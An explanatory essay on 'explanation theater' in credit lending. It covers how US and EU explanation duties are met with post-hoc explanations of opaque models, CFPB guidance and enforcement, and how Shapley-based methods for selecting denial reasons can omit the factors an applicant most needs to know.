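# Explanation theater: meeting legal explanation duties with after-the-fact accounts of opaque models

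## What explanation duties are for, and what post-hoc explanations supply

An explanation duty is a legal requirement to tell a person why or how an automated system reached a decision about them. Laws in the United States and Europe impose this duty on firms for certain decisions. In the plainest case, a bank uses a statistical model to score a loan application, rejects it, and sends the applicant a letter, called an adverse action notice, that lists the principal reasons. These might be length of employment, limited credit experience, and number of recent inquiries on the applicant's credit bureau report, which are among the sample reasons in Regulation B, the US rule on credit denials. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) examines this rule in one of its case studies.

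The letter doesn't show how the bank arrived at its reasons. The bank may have scored her on a one-page points table and read the reasons off it. Or it may have used a model that nobody at the bank can follow, and had a second piece of software produce the reasons after the refusal. Explanation theater means supplying explanations, whether honestly or not, that formally satisfy a duty but give nobody the understanding that the duty exists to secure.

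### Models and explanations

An interpretable model is simple enough that its own workings serve as the explanation. For example, a scoring table that adds 20 points for two years in the same job, subtracts five for each recent credit inquiry and rejects scores below 100 is interpretable, because anyone who has it can recompute the decision. A model is opaque if people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even with full access to it. A secret model can still be interpretable, as when a bank keeps its points table confidential. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, add that opacity depends on the observer, since a model may be clear to its developers but opaque to the loan officer.

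A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterward. Two kinds matter most for letters like the one above. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both with a refused borrower. Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the responsibility for the output, so the borrower learns that his low income counted toward the refusal. The software typically feeds the model altered versions of his application, records how the score changes, and divides the change among the inputs. A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have produced a different decision. The software searches for a similar application that the model would have approved and reports the difference, so the borrower learns that he would have received the loan with 10,000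 euros more income.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did for a given input, whether or not what it did was sensible. A faithful explanation of an absurd decision gives the absurd reason for it, which the person affected often needs to know.

### What the duties are for

According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, US legislators, regulators and courts have given two main reasons for requiring lenders to explain their decisions. Consumers who know the reasons for a decision can fix errors or improve their credit. Lenders who must give reasons will also, as the Senate put it in 1976, "effectively be discouraged from discriminatory practices". The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, adds a further aim by giving people a right to contest certain automated decisions. Explanation duties therefore serve three purposes, each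 with different requirements: correcting errors, contesting decisions, and deterring decisions that a firm could not defend.

One purpose of an explanation is to let the applicant correct errors. If the credit bureau has mixed up her file with a namesake's and included four of the namesake's inquiries, she will look for the mistake only if the letter mentions inquiries. The letter will mention them only if the method for choosing reasons picks the inputs that moved her score. She doesn't need to know how the model works, but the letter must accurately identify which inputs mattered, in words concrete enough for her to compare with her own papers. Errors in the model itself are harder to catch. If the model lowers the score of everyone who recently changed jobs, including people who moved to a better-paid one, then "length of employment" is a faithful reason but still hides the fault, because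 it doesn't explain how the model used that input.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, calls a decision contestable when the affected person can examine the reasoning, find a specific point of disagreement and challenge it. In practice, if a loan applicant refutes the bank's stated reason, the bank should have to decide again. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an overview of the law, credits the legal scholars Edwards and Veale with the point that an accurate attribution can still fail as an explanation, because it gives the person no way to challenge the decision or have a mistake corrected.

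Explanation duties deter firms when they choose their variables, before any applicant opens a letter. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* quotes an officer of one creditor, who said that the duty makes developers ask whether they would be comfortable telling the world what they rely on. Deterrence doesn't require the applicant to understand anything, but it does require the firm to expect that an indefensible reason will come out and have consequences. The paper also uses Metcalf and colleagues' account of accountability, which has three parts: someone who supplies information, a forum that evaluates it, and changes that follow. If a firm writes its own explanations and nobody else checks them, it fills all three roles itself.

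Some analysts doubt that credit notices ever helped consumers much, because they find the notices rarely actionable or consumer-friendly. Since they object to the notices themselves, a points table alone would not resolve their complaint.

### The charge, step by step

The case against post-hoc explanations as a means of compliance has two conclusions, one about cost and one about purpose.

1. Explanation duties bind firms that use automated decisions.
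2. Real understanding of how a system decides is costly.
3. Post-hoc explanations are cheap.
4. Authorities accept them without testing them.
5. So firms that use opaque models avoid the cost of understanding them.
6. Post-hoc explanations do not expose errors.
7. So the purpose of the duties is defeated.

Statutes and court judgments determine whether explanation duties are legally binding. In Europe, scholars argued for six years over whether the GDPR created a right to explanation at all, and the EU's Court of Justice did not explain what that right requires until February 2025.

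Judging what it costs firms to understand their models requires different evidence, namely firms' own accounts and comparisons of interpretable and opaque models on the same data. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) warns that building explanation into a system takes real engineering work and may burden smaller companies. This supports the claim that explanation is expensive, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a cheap substitute is available. Babic and Cohen (2023) hold that interpretable models involve real performance trade-offs. Where an interpretable model would perform just as well, a firm has no such trade-off to avoid, so its preference for an opaque model needs some other explanation.

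The strongest reason to think post-hoc explanation methods are cheap is how they are built. Bordt and colleagues observe that these methods do not limit the model's complexity or require the firm to disclose the model, so a bank can add one to a system already in use. Working out what the bank pays in licences and staff time would require its invoices. Total market size is a poor guide, because one forecast of $16.2 billion for the explainability market by 2028 shows that firms buy such tools but not what the alternative would have cost them.

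The conclusion about cost depends most on the claim that authorities accept explanations without testing them. The direct evidence would be enforcement files, examination manuals and court rulings that show whether authorities asked if the stated reasons drove the decision. Studies of lawyers are weaker evidence because they don't show what regulators do. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked legal scholars whether technical explanations complied with the GDPR. Their verdicts were mixed, and the study could not conclude that any one method complied. It also found that the scholars might have gaps in their knowledge of the technical properties of explanations. The scholars' reluctance to approve the explanations counts against easy acceptance, but the possible gaps suggest that a legally trained official might not know what to test.

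Besides the four opening premises, the conclusion about cost assumes that the firm would have paid to understand its model if the cheap tool had not been available. It might instead have kept human underwriters or left the market. The best evidence would come from a firm that lost the cheap tool and had to choose among these options.

An experiment can test whether explanations expose errors by planting a fault in a model, giving explanations to only some people, and counting who finds it. Most of the criticism so far instead argues from how the explanation methods work. Leonelli objects that they are unstable, since two nearly identical applications can receive the same decision and very different explanations. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* argues that an approximation is a poor basis for overturning a decision because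 its accuracy isn't guaranteed. Afroogh and colleagues go furthest, arguing that a post-hoc explanation must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They reason that if the explanatory model matched the original completely, the original would be interpretable and would need no explaining.

That last argument holds for a copy of the whole model but not for a counterfactual explanation, which makes a claim about one application. The bank can check that claim by running the altered application through the model. If the model approves it, the claim is true. A true claim this narrow may still be useless for finding errors, which is why the experiments matter.

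The conclusion about purpose also goes further than the premise about errors supports. Even if no applicant can use an explanation, having to give one might lead a bank to drop a variable it would be embarrassed to disclose. Testing this would require evidence of what firms removed from their models and why. Other measures can also serve the purposes of explanation duties. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* lists measures of a system's overall performance among the alternatives to explanation, and a regulator can compare refusal rates across groups without explanation letters.

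### Deception, selection and untested sincerity

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative from adversarial settings. A developer looking for a bug and the colleague who supplies an explanation want the same thing from it. A bank and an applicant it has rejected do not, because the applicant may use the explanation against the bank. *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (2023) likewise notes that most research assumes designers explain in good faith, which may not hold under audit. Opposed interests make abuse possible but do not show that it happens, and the term "theater" covers three practices that leave different evidence.

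An explanation is deceptive when the firm knows that the stated reasons did not drive the decision, or when it tunes the explanation software to hide the ones that did. Researchers have repeatedly shown that such software can be manipulated this way. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers could use post-hoc explanations to create a false sense of understanding and control. Both points concern what is possible. Showing that a particular firm deceived anyone requires internal messages, testimony, or a comparison of its explanation letters with its model.

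**Selective choice among true explanations.** A bank might truthfully tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income. It might be equally true that she would have got it with a different postcode. If the bank mentions only income, she never learns a fact that could point to discrimination. Bordt and colleagues consider this the deeper problem, since a complex model with many inputs allows many explanations and an outsider who sees one cannot tell what the others were. However, selecting an explanation is not wrong in itself. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) draws on philosophy and the social sciences to argue that good answers to why-questions are always selective, and a letter with two hundred reasons would help nobody. It would be evidence of misuse if someone with access to the model generated the alternative explanations for many applicants and found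 that the bank's choices consistently favoured the bank.

**Sincere but untested explanations.** Here the bank installs a well-known package and believes its output, but never carries out a validation of reasons, which tests whether the method for selecting reasons picks the ones that drove the decision. The bank has not lied, but nobody knows whether its letters are right. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) suggests how this can happen. In that experiment, developers wrote explanations for end users under a policy that required clear and accessible explanations, and none complied fully. Some misused the software and produced explanations that were technically wrong, while others provided unlabelled charts. Of the explanations meant for patients, 22 percent relied on medical terms such as "neovascularization" without further context. The researchers judged almost all the explanations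 incomprehensible to their intended readers, but this was their own assessment, and the study involved no regulator.

When a firm sincerely gives a faulty explanation, the evidence is mostly that nobody tested it, and the remedy is to test it. Babic and Cohen call post-hoc methods "insincere-by-design", which attributes the insincerity to the method regardless of what its users believe. The phrase fits an approximation that a firm presents as the bank's actual reasoning, but it obscures a difference that matters for liability, between a firm that hid its reasons and one that trusted its vendor.

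### Symbolic compliance and the word "theater"

Sociologists were describing a similar pattern in schools and hospitals by the 1970s. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organizations adopt the offices, programs and procedures their surroundings regard as proper, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so, whether or not these structures work. Since official procedure and actual work often conflict, organizations keep them apart, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Organizations also avoid inspection, because it would reveal the gap, and accrediting agencies, boards and government bodies help by taking the structures at face value. Meyer and Rowan write that the confidence and good faith holding such an organization together are "in no way fraudulent", so sincere but untested explanation fits their account better than deception does.

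The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman carried the idea into employment law. Her 1992 article, summarized in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, starts with US civil rights law, which forbade discrimination without clearly defining it and so left employers to work out what compliance meant. They created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly inferred the absence of discrimination from the mere presence of such structures. The employers' measures are known as symbolic compliance, and Edelman discusses the courts' deference to them in a chapter of her book *Working Law* (2016).

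Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same sample to ask whether deference changed who won. They counted a judge as deferring if the judge never considered whether a structure was adequate, called it adequate while reciting facts that showed otherwise, or admitted the defect and relied on the structure anyway. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), the employer's procedure told staff to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, but the plaintiff's supervisor was the man she accused. The court acknowledged this and still ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do". Across the sample, employers were much more likely to win outright when judges deferred. The analysis controlled for the type of claim, the court and the judge's politics, but the result is still a correlation among written opinions. Judges may defer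 more often when claims are weak, and those claims may be likely to lose anyway.

This is a precedent for the premise that authorities accept what they do not test, but it cannot establish that premise for explanation duties, because the opinions concern another field of law and end in 1999. A court can only guess how a grievance procedure would have treated people who never used it, whereas an examiner with access to a model can rerun a refused application in an afternoon, so the examiner has less excuse for not testing.

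The term "explainability theater" is recent, and its origin is uncertain. It appears in a 2025 article by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group on whether human oversight reduces the need for explainability. Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Explainability* reproduces the text, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Technology* page lists the article. The term appears in the third recommendation, which is about how an organization can avoid it. The article puts the term in quotation marks, but doesn't define it or credit it to any of the thirty experts on its panel. A newsletter, Moative's *Your AI system can explain everything and control nothing*, says that the panel coined the term, but the article doesn't claim this, and the quotation marks could indicate either a borrowed phrase or a new one. The law firm Jones Walker uses a similar term, "compliance theater", as the opposite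 of genuine transparency.

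## Credit denial notices at US auto lenders

The duty to give reasons for a credit denial comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending. When Congress passed it in 1974, the act covered only sex and marital status. Congress reenacted it in 1976 with a longer list of forbidden grounds, including race, religion, national origin and age. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the detailed rules, called Regulation B, and in 2011 most of the responsibility for them passed to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB's latest amendment, describes this history. The Board kept its own version for most car dealers, but the CFPB's version covers the finance companies that lend through them.

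### What a notice must contain

A lender has 30 days after it receives a complete application to tell the applicant what it decided. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons in writing or explain how to obtain them. Under the CFPB's official comments on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that relies on a credit score must name every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, such as the age of the car, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

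The comments otherwise require little. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may read "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The regulation sets no number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. A lender can therefore comply with four short phrases. Lenders must also send applicants the key factors behind any credit bureau score they used, but copying those factors into the notice does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the denial, because the bureau's score is not the lender's decision.

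The comments describe two acceptable methods for picking the reasons, both suited to a points table, and lenders may use any other method that produces substantially similar results. In the first, the lender calculates the average points on each factor for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. The principal reasons for a refusal are the factors on which the refused applicant falls furthest below those averages. For example, an applicant might get 10 points for time in her job, where the average is 30, and 15 points for recent inquiries, where the average is 18. Her shortfalls are 20 and 3, so time in her job comes first. The second method uses the averages of all applicants instead.

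This arithmetic requires a separate score for each factor. A points table provides these scores, but an opaque model typically gives a single score for the whole application, so the lender first needs a post-hoc method to divide that score among the inputs. The comments give no guidance on how to judge whether results are "substantially similar" when the model has no factor scores for comparison.

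### The circulars and the dispute over detail

The CFPB applied these rules to complex models in two circulars, which are guidance for the agencies enforcing federal consumer finance law. In Circular 2022-03, issued in May 2022, it took the position that a lender cannot excuse a defective notice by pointing to the complexity of its own technology. According to a footnote, post-hoc explanations approximate the model, and lenders must be able to validate the approximations, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". The consumer organization Consumer Reports quotes this footnote in *Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Services Sector* (2024), a letter to the US Treasury. Consumer Reports went further than the CFPB, which allowed post-hoc methods that lenders could validate. It argued that these methods may be insufficient when a consumer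 needs the specific factors behind a consequential decision, and that there is then a strong case for interpretable models.

In September 2023, the CFPB issued Circular 2023-03 on the sample notices attached to Regulation B. These include a checklist of common reasons, such as "unable to verify income", and a space for others. The CFPB warned that ticking a box satisfies the duty only if the reason listed is the real one and is specific enough. It gave the example of a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would probably have to name the type of shop, its location or the goods.

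Lawyers writing in the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a blog on lending law, objected that the CFPB was asking for far more detail than the broad, generic reasons listed on its own forms provide. A lender that used purchase records would have to give precise reasons, while one that used ordinary credit bureau data would only have to tick "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others". The lawyers also thought the circular was not specific to AI, since any lender using data that the forms do not mention would face the same demand.

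In the circular, which Compliance Alliance reproduces, the CFPB replies that the sample forms are only illustrations and that a lender cannot rely on an unmodified checklist that omits its principal reasons. This reply rests on the regulation as well as the CFPB's opinion of it. In the appendix to its parallel version of the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, the Federal Reserve Board tells lenders to add or substitute their real reasons where the form lacks them. A lender does not comply by ticking the closest listed reason when it used a different one.

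That covers the case where the lender's true reason is missing from the form, but it does not fully answer the complaint about detail. "Purchasing history" may be accurate but very broad, and the comments do not require the lender to say how the factor counted. The better argument for more detail is that applicants need reasons they can check. An applicant can order a credit report that shows her delinquent debts, but she usually has no comparable file on her purchasing history.

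### What the examiners found

CFPB examiners then looked at how auto lenders were producing their notices. The agency published the results in January 2025 in a special edition of *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), its periodic report on examination findings. The lenders used machine-learning scoring models, some with more than a thousand input variables. A notice has room for about four reasons, so a lender with a thousand inputs leaves nearly all of them out, and the notice's accuracy depends heavily on how the lender chooses which to include.

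The examiners concluded that the lenders had not done enough to ensure their notices complied, including in how they selected reasons when a refusal depended on the model's score. The lenders also had not validated that their selection processes produced accurate results. The examiners directed them to test and validate the methods they used to identify principal reasons. The lenders updated their policies and submitted reports on their validation efforts, which the examiners were still reviewing when the CFPB published its account. The CFPB mentions no fine, no order to replace a model with a simpler one, and no corrected letters to people who had already received untested reasons.

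In the same edition, examiners report that auto lenders kept any variable that their analysis showed contributed to accuracy, without requiring an assessment of how much. The lenders had no adequate process for reviewing variables for discrimination risks before putting them into a model, and they lacked clear business justifications for using the inputs they had identified as most predictive of characteristics such as race. This is some evidence against the theory that explanation duties deter firms from choosing questionable variables, because these lenders already had to disclose their principal reasons and still did not review their inputs adequately. The duty may still have kept out a few variables that would have looked especially bad in a letter, since the examiners describe only the inputs that lenders kept.

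The examiners found that the lenders had not tested the reasons in their notices, but the CFPB gives no example of a notice with a wrong reason. It names no lender and gives no count. To protect anonymity, it generally refers to institutions in the plural even when a finding may concern only one, so "auto lenders" could mean a single company. It also does not allege that anyone tuned the explanation software to hide a reason, so on this evidence the case belongs with sincere but untested explanation.

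Few figures exist on how common the problem is. Consumer Reports cites a 2021 survey by FICO, the credit scoring company, in which 65 percent of responding companies could not explain how specific AI decisions were made. Consumer Reports does not say how many of those companies were lenders, and being unable to explain decisions is different from failing to test explanations.

The examinations show that authorities sometimes question the explanations lenders give. CFPB staff rightly asked whether the lenders' method for choosing denial reasons was accurate, and objected when the lenders could not answer. The staff also had the technical skill to run tests themselves. In examinations of credit card lenders, they used open-source tools to build alternative versions of the lenders' scoring models and see whether less discriminatory ones could predict about as well. The CFPB says it checked whether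 the auto lenders had tested their method for choosing reasons, but it does not report running a test itself.

An order to "test and validate" also lets the lender decide what counts as a good result. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that established tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. A lender could therefore choose the test that favours the method it already has, and an examiner who reads only the final report might not notice.

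### The withdrawal of the circulars and the 2026 rule

Four months after publishing these findings, the CFPB withdrew much of its guidance. On May 12, 2025, it announced that it was withdrawing 67 documents while it reviewed them, and that the withdrawal was not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The documents include the 2022 circular, listed in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, and the 2023 circular, listed in Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025).

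The CFPB withdrew the circulars without finding that they had misread the law. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, points out in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the CFPB did not question the content or conclusions of any of the documents it withdrew. The act, the regulation and the official comments stayed in place, so lenders still have to give accurate reasons.

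The CFPB's express guidance that a lender using post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them is no longer in place. Without the circular, the duty to test must be inferred from the duty to be accurate. The inference is reasonable, since a lender that has never tested its method cannot know whether it complies. But if such a lender happens to state the right reasons, it can argue that it has met the accuracy requirement, and nobody can distinguish it from a lender that states the wrong ones without testing the method.

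In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* identifies three major changes, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. The changes, effective July 21, 2026, cover liability for discriminatory effects, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programs for disadvantaged groups.

An accurate notice can nevertheless achieve less, because the CFPB now provides that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorize disparate-impact claims. These claims challenge a neutral rule that falls more heavily on a protected group and has no adequate justification. The Supreme Court has never examined whether the Act authorizes them. If a notice truthfully cites the default rate among former students of an applicant's college, she may suspect that this factor disproportionately excludes Black applicants,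 but she can no longer rely on Regulation B to challenge it on that ground. She would have to show intentional discrimination or use another law.

### Who examines the reasons now

The CFPB can examine a nonbank auto lender as a "larger participant" in the market if the lender makes or acquires at least 10,000 auto loans and leases a year. Banks and credit unions come under separate provisions. In August 2025 the agency asked for comments on raising this threshold, in *Defining Larger Participants of the Automobile Financing Market* (2025), because it was concerned about compliance costs for smaller lenders and about spreading its limited resources too widely. It also estimated how much each option would narrow its oversight.

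| Loans and leases a year | Nonbank lenders covered | Share of originations | Type of lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (the 2015 rule) | 63 | 94% | Prime and subprime |
| 300,000 | 17 | 79% | 12 mainly prime, 5 with some subprime |
| 550,000 | 11 | 66% | 9 mainly prime, 2 with some subprime |
| 1,050,000 | 5 | 42% | All prime-focused finance arms of carmakers |

Subprime lenders serve people with past credit problems, low incomes or short credit histories, who probably need an accurate denial notice more than most people do. The highest threshold would exempt every lender that specializes in these borrowers from this form of supervision. But a request for comments does not change the rules, and having the power to examine 63 lenders never meant that the CFPB examined all of them in a given year.

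Mondaq's *Auto Loan Origination and Servicing* reports that the CFPB continued its supervisory work in 2025 but brought only one enforcement action. For 2026, it predicts that federal oversight will be limited, especially for midsize and independent lenders, and that state attorneys general will help compensate.

In one example of state enforcement, the Massachusetts Attorney General announced a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025 with Earnest Operations, a student lender rather than an auto lender (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Her office treated alleged breaches of the federal notice rules as unfair and deceptive practices under state law, so it did not need the CFPB to act. Earnest denies the allegations, and the settlement took the place of a lawsuit.

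According to the office's account in the agreement, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, employees who refused an application by hand had to pick reasons from a drop-down menu. Versions of the menu left out educational variables that the models used, including the default rate at the applicant's college. When the true reason was missing, employees chose another one, a practice that the appendix to Regulation B prohibits. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. Sometimes it produced no specific reason, and an employee then had to work out why the underwriting model had refused the applicant, with no insight into how that model had decided.

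The automatic tool failed because the model was opaque, but a limited menu of reasons can make notices wrong even when the model is interpretable. Earnest's early model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard with variables and weights that people had selected, so in principle staff could have read the real reasons for a denial off it. If the allegations are right, some notices could still be wrong because the software's menu didn't include the real reason.

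Earnest agreed to adopt methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for underwriting, although the agreement does not define "interpretable". The company must also be able to validate each reason on every notice. This is stricter than the CFPB's direction to auto lenders, which concerned their methods. A method might pass a general test and still produce a wrong reason for 5 percent of applicants.

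Testing the argument about cost requires a firm that loses the cheap tool and has to choose what to do instead. The agreement's term on interpretable models brings Earnest close to that situation, but the agreement contains no estimate of what the change would cost. The $2.5 million settlement doesn't show the cost of inaccurate notices either, because it covers all the allegations, including those about race and immigration status.

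Earnest must review its own compliance within 180 days, correct any problems it finds and report to the Attorney General's office. It must then report again each year for three years. The office can also request raw data on Massachusetts consumers, which might let it check whether the stated reasons drove the decisions. The office has agreed to keep Earnest's confidential information private, so the public may never see the results.

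## A bank's method for picking the reasons for a denial

A lender with an opaque model cannot directly apply the points-table methods in the official comments on Regulation B, so it needs another way to pick its reasons. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, proposes one. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the bank later filed a patent application for the procedure. The application doesn't show that the bank uses the procedure, but the paper describes it in enough detail for an outsider to check which reasons it picks and which it leaves out.

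### The procedure

The model estimates the probability that an applicant will default, and the bank refuses anyone above a cutoff. The bank converts this probability into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of default (the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment). A 20 percent chance of default gives odds of 0.25, or log-odds of about −1.4. Higher log-odds mean higher risk. The bank then takes four steps.

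1. It groups closely related inputs into factors. Three measures of missed payments, for instance, become a single factor, delinquency.
2. It chooses a reference applicant, a profile that the model would approve.
3. It divides the difference between the two applicants' log-odds among the factors.
4. It names the factors with the largest shares as the principal reasons.

Dividing the difference is easy when the model adds up separate points for each factor, because each factor's share is then the difference in its points. It is harder when factors interact. Suppose high utilization (using a large part of one's credit limit) counts heavily against people with short credit histories but hardly against others. The bank then has to decide how much of the combined effect to assign to each factor.

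Nair and colleagues use the Shapley value, an attribution rule that averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. In the version with a reference applicant, called baseline Shapley, the bank starts from the reference applicant's file and switches one factor at a time to the refused applicant's values, until the whole file is hers. Each factor's share is the average change in the score when that factor switches:

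φₖ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

- φₖ is the share that factor k receives.
- n is the number of factors, and S is any group of factors that leaves out k. The sum, Σ, covers every such group, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the log-odds score of a hybrid file, with the refused applicant's values for the factors in S and the reference applicant's values for the rest.
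- v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) is the change in that score when factor k switches too.
- |S| is the number of factors in S, and an exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every smaller one down to 1, so 3! is 6 (0! counts as 1). The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in S switch before k.

The shares always add up to the difference between the two scores. To calculate them, the bank must score every possible hybrid, which means 16 files for four factors and about a million for 20. Nair and colleagues consider 20 factors manageable.

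An example of the procedure uses simulated data on 50,000 card customers, with ten inputs and a cutoff of 25 percent for the probability of default. The reference applicant is a composite that takes the 75th percentile of each input and has a default probability of 1.6 percent. One refused applicant has a default probability of 29.4 percent. Once the inputs are grouped, the age of her credit history accounts for 59 percent of the difference in log-odds between her and the reference applicant, and recent inquiries account for 36 percent, so these become the two reasons for her denial.

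She missed approval by only 0.22 in log-odds, but the procedure divides up the 3.24 difference between her and a reference applicant who is much safer than the cutoff requires. More than nine-tenths of the difference that the shares explain is therefore beyond what she needed for approval. Each of her two reasons contributed more than 1, so correcting either would probably have been enough, but she would not learn this from the notice.

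Another refused applicant, with a default probability of 85.8 percent, shows why the grouping matters. Before grouping, the two largest shares come from the number of accounts at least 30 days late and the total amount past due, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments twice. After grouping, delinquency counts as one reason and the age of his credit history becomes the other.

Grouping also makes the hybrid files more realistic. If the bank switched two closely related inputs separately, it could score files unlike any in its data, and the model is unreliable on such files. Grouping prevents this only within a factor, since a hybrid may still combine one person's delinquencies with another's inquiries in a way that hardly ever occurs.

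The researchers also constrained the model so that predicted risk could move in only one direction as each of six of the ten inputs increased. For example, an extra missed payment could never improve an applicant's score. In their view, a model that breaks such rules cannot produce reasonable explanations. In a test on new data from simulated customers, the constrained model predicted slightly better than an unconstrained one, scoring 0.797 against 0.787 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A bank that followed their advice would have to change its model as well as add an explanation tool.

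### A notice that omits the most useful correction

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which the procedure leaves out the factors an applicant would most want to know about. The applicant has a short credit history, high utilization, a delinquency and several inquiries. Short history and high utilization together add 4 to her log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the rest of her file.

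The first of history and utilization to switch adds nothing, and the second adds the full 4. Each comes second in half of all possible orders, so each averages 2. A notice with two reasons therefore lists delinquency and inquiries.

Suppose the bank would approve her if her log-odds fell by 3.5, a threshold that is not part of the original example.

| Factor | Shapley value | On the two-reason notice? | Fall in log-odds if she corrects only this factor | Approved? |
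|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | No | 4 | Yes |
| High utilization | 2 | No | 4 | Yes |
| Delinquency | 3 | Yes | 3 | No |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | Yes | 2.5 | No |

Correcting either of the factors missing from the notice would be enough to get her approved. If she relies on the notice, she would have to correct both of the factors it names to be approved, which would lower her log-odds by 5.5. The omission does most harm if the credit bureau has misreported her utilization, because disputing that one entry would reverse the refusal, and the notice gives her no reason to check it.

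Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in others. Shanklin and colleagues describe a penalty that applies if either of two factors is adverse. When both are adverse, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors score zero under this ranking. If the penalty is again 4, each factor's Shapley value is again 2. Someone who sees only the Shapley values therefore cannot tell whether correcting one factor would remove the whole penalty or none of it.

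The bank can find the effect of changing one factor alone without running the model again. The 16 hybrids it has already scored include the files in which only one factor takes the reference applicant's value, and one of those scores shows that lower utilization alone would reduce her log-odds by 4. A bank could use these scores to add to its list of reasons any factor whose correction alone would reverse the refusal. For an applicant who narrowly missed approval, that list might be long, and the bank would still need a rule for shortening it.

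### The choice of reference applicant

The calculation above assumed a reference applicant with a long history and low utilization. The penalty of 4 applies only to someone with both a short history and high utilization, so the model would give the same score to someone with only a short history or only high utilization. A bank could use any of these three people as the reference, and each would lead to a different notice.

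| Reference applicant | History | Utilization | Delinquency | Inquiries | Reasons on the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long history, low utilization | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Delinquency, inquiries |
| Long history, high utilization | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | History, delinquency |
| Short history, low utilization | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | Utilization, delinquency |

All three calculations are correct. They differ because a factor always gets a share of zero when the two applicants are alike on it, however much it matters to the model. If a bank compared a refused applicant only with approved people from her own postcode, postcode could never appear among her reasons, which would weaken the duty's deterrent effect.

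Zest AI's *Model explainability reexplained* (2025), a vendor's guide for lenders, calls Shapley's mathematics "the only defensible way to explain how ML models make decisions". Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets a particular set of desirable conditions. But the proof takes the score of every combination as given. Those scores depend on the reference applicant, so the proof gives no grounds for choosing among the three notices.

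Nair and colleagues list several possible references without recommending one. They say that using values at or near the maximum is common practice, but suggest that medians might be more reasonable. The nearest profile that the model would approve is the most favourable choice for the applicant, because it shows the smallest changes she needs to make. However, the bank would then use a different reference for each person, which might be hard to explain to customers. Another option is the nearest such profile she could reach by changing only what she can control.

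Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval line. A notice explains why the bank refused an applicant instead of approving her, so it should compare her with the standard she failed to meet. One of the methods in the official comments works this way, and applicants can also see from a nearby reference where they fell short. These are good reasons to reject the very safe composite in the Wells Fargo illustration, but many different people are just above any approval line.

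*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) reports a simulation of how much the choice of reference applicants matters. Sudjianto also co-wrote the Wells Fargo procedure. The researchers generated artificial credit files, trained a model on them and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. For each refusal, they used 50 reference applicants who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or because the model sorted them similarly to the refused applicant. Switching from random to similar references changed the top reason for 32 percent of refused applicants.

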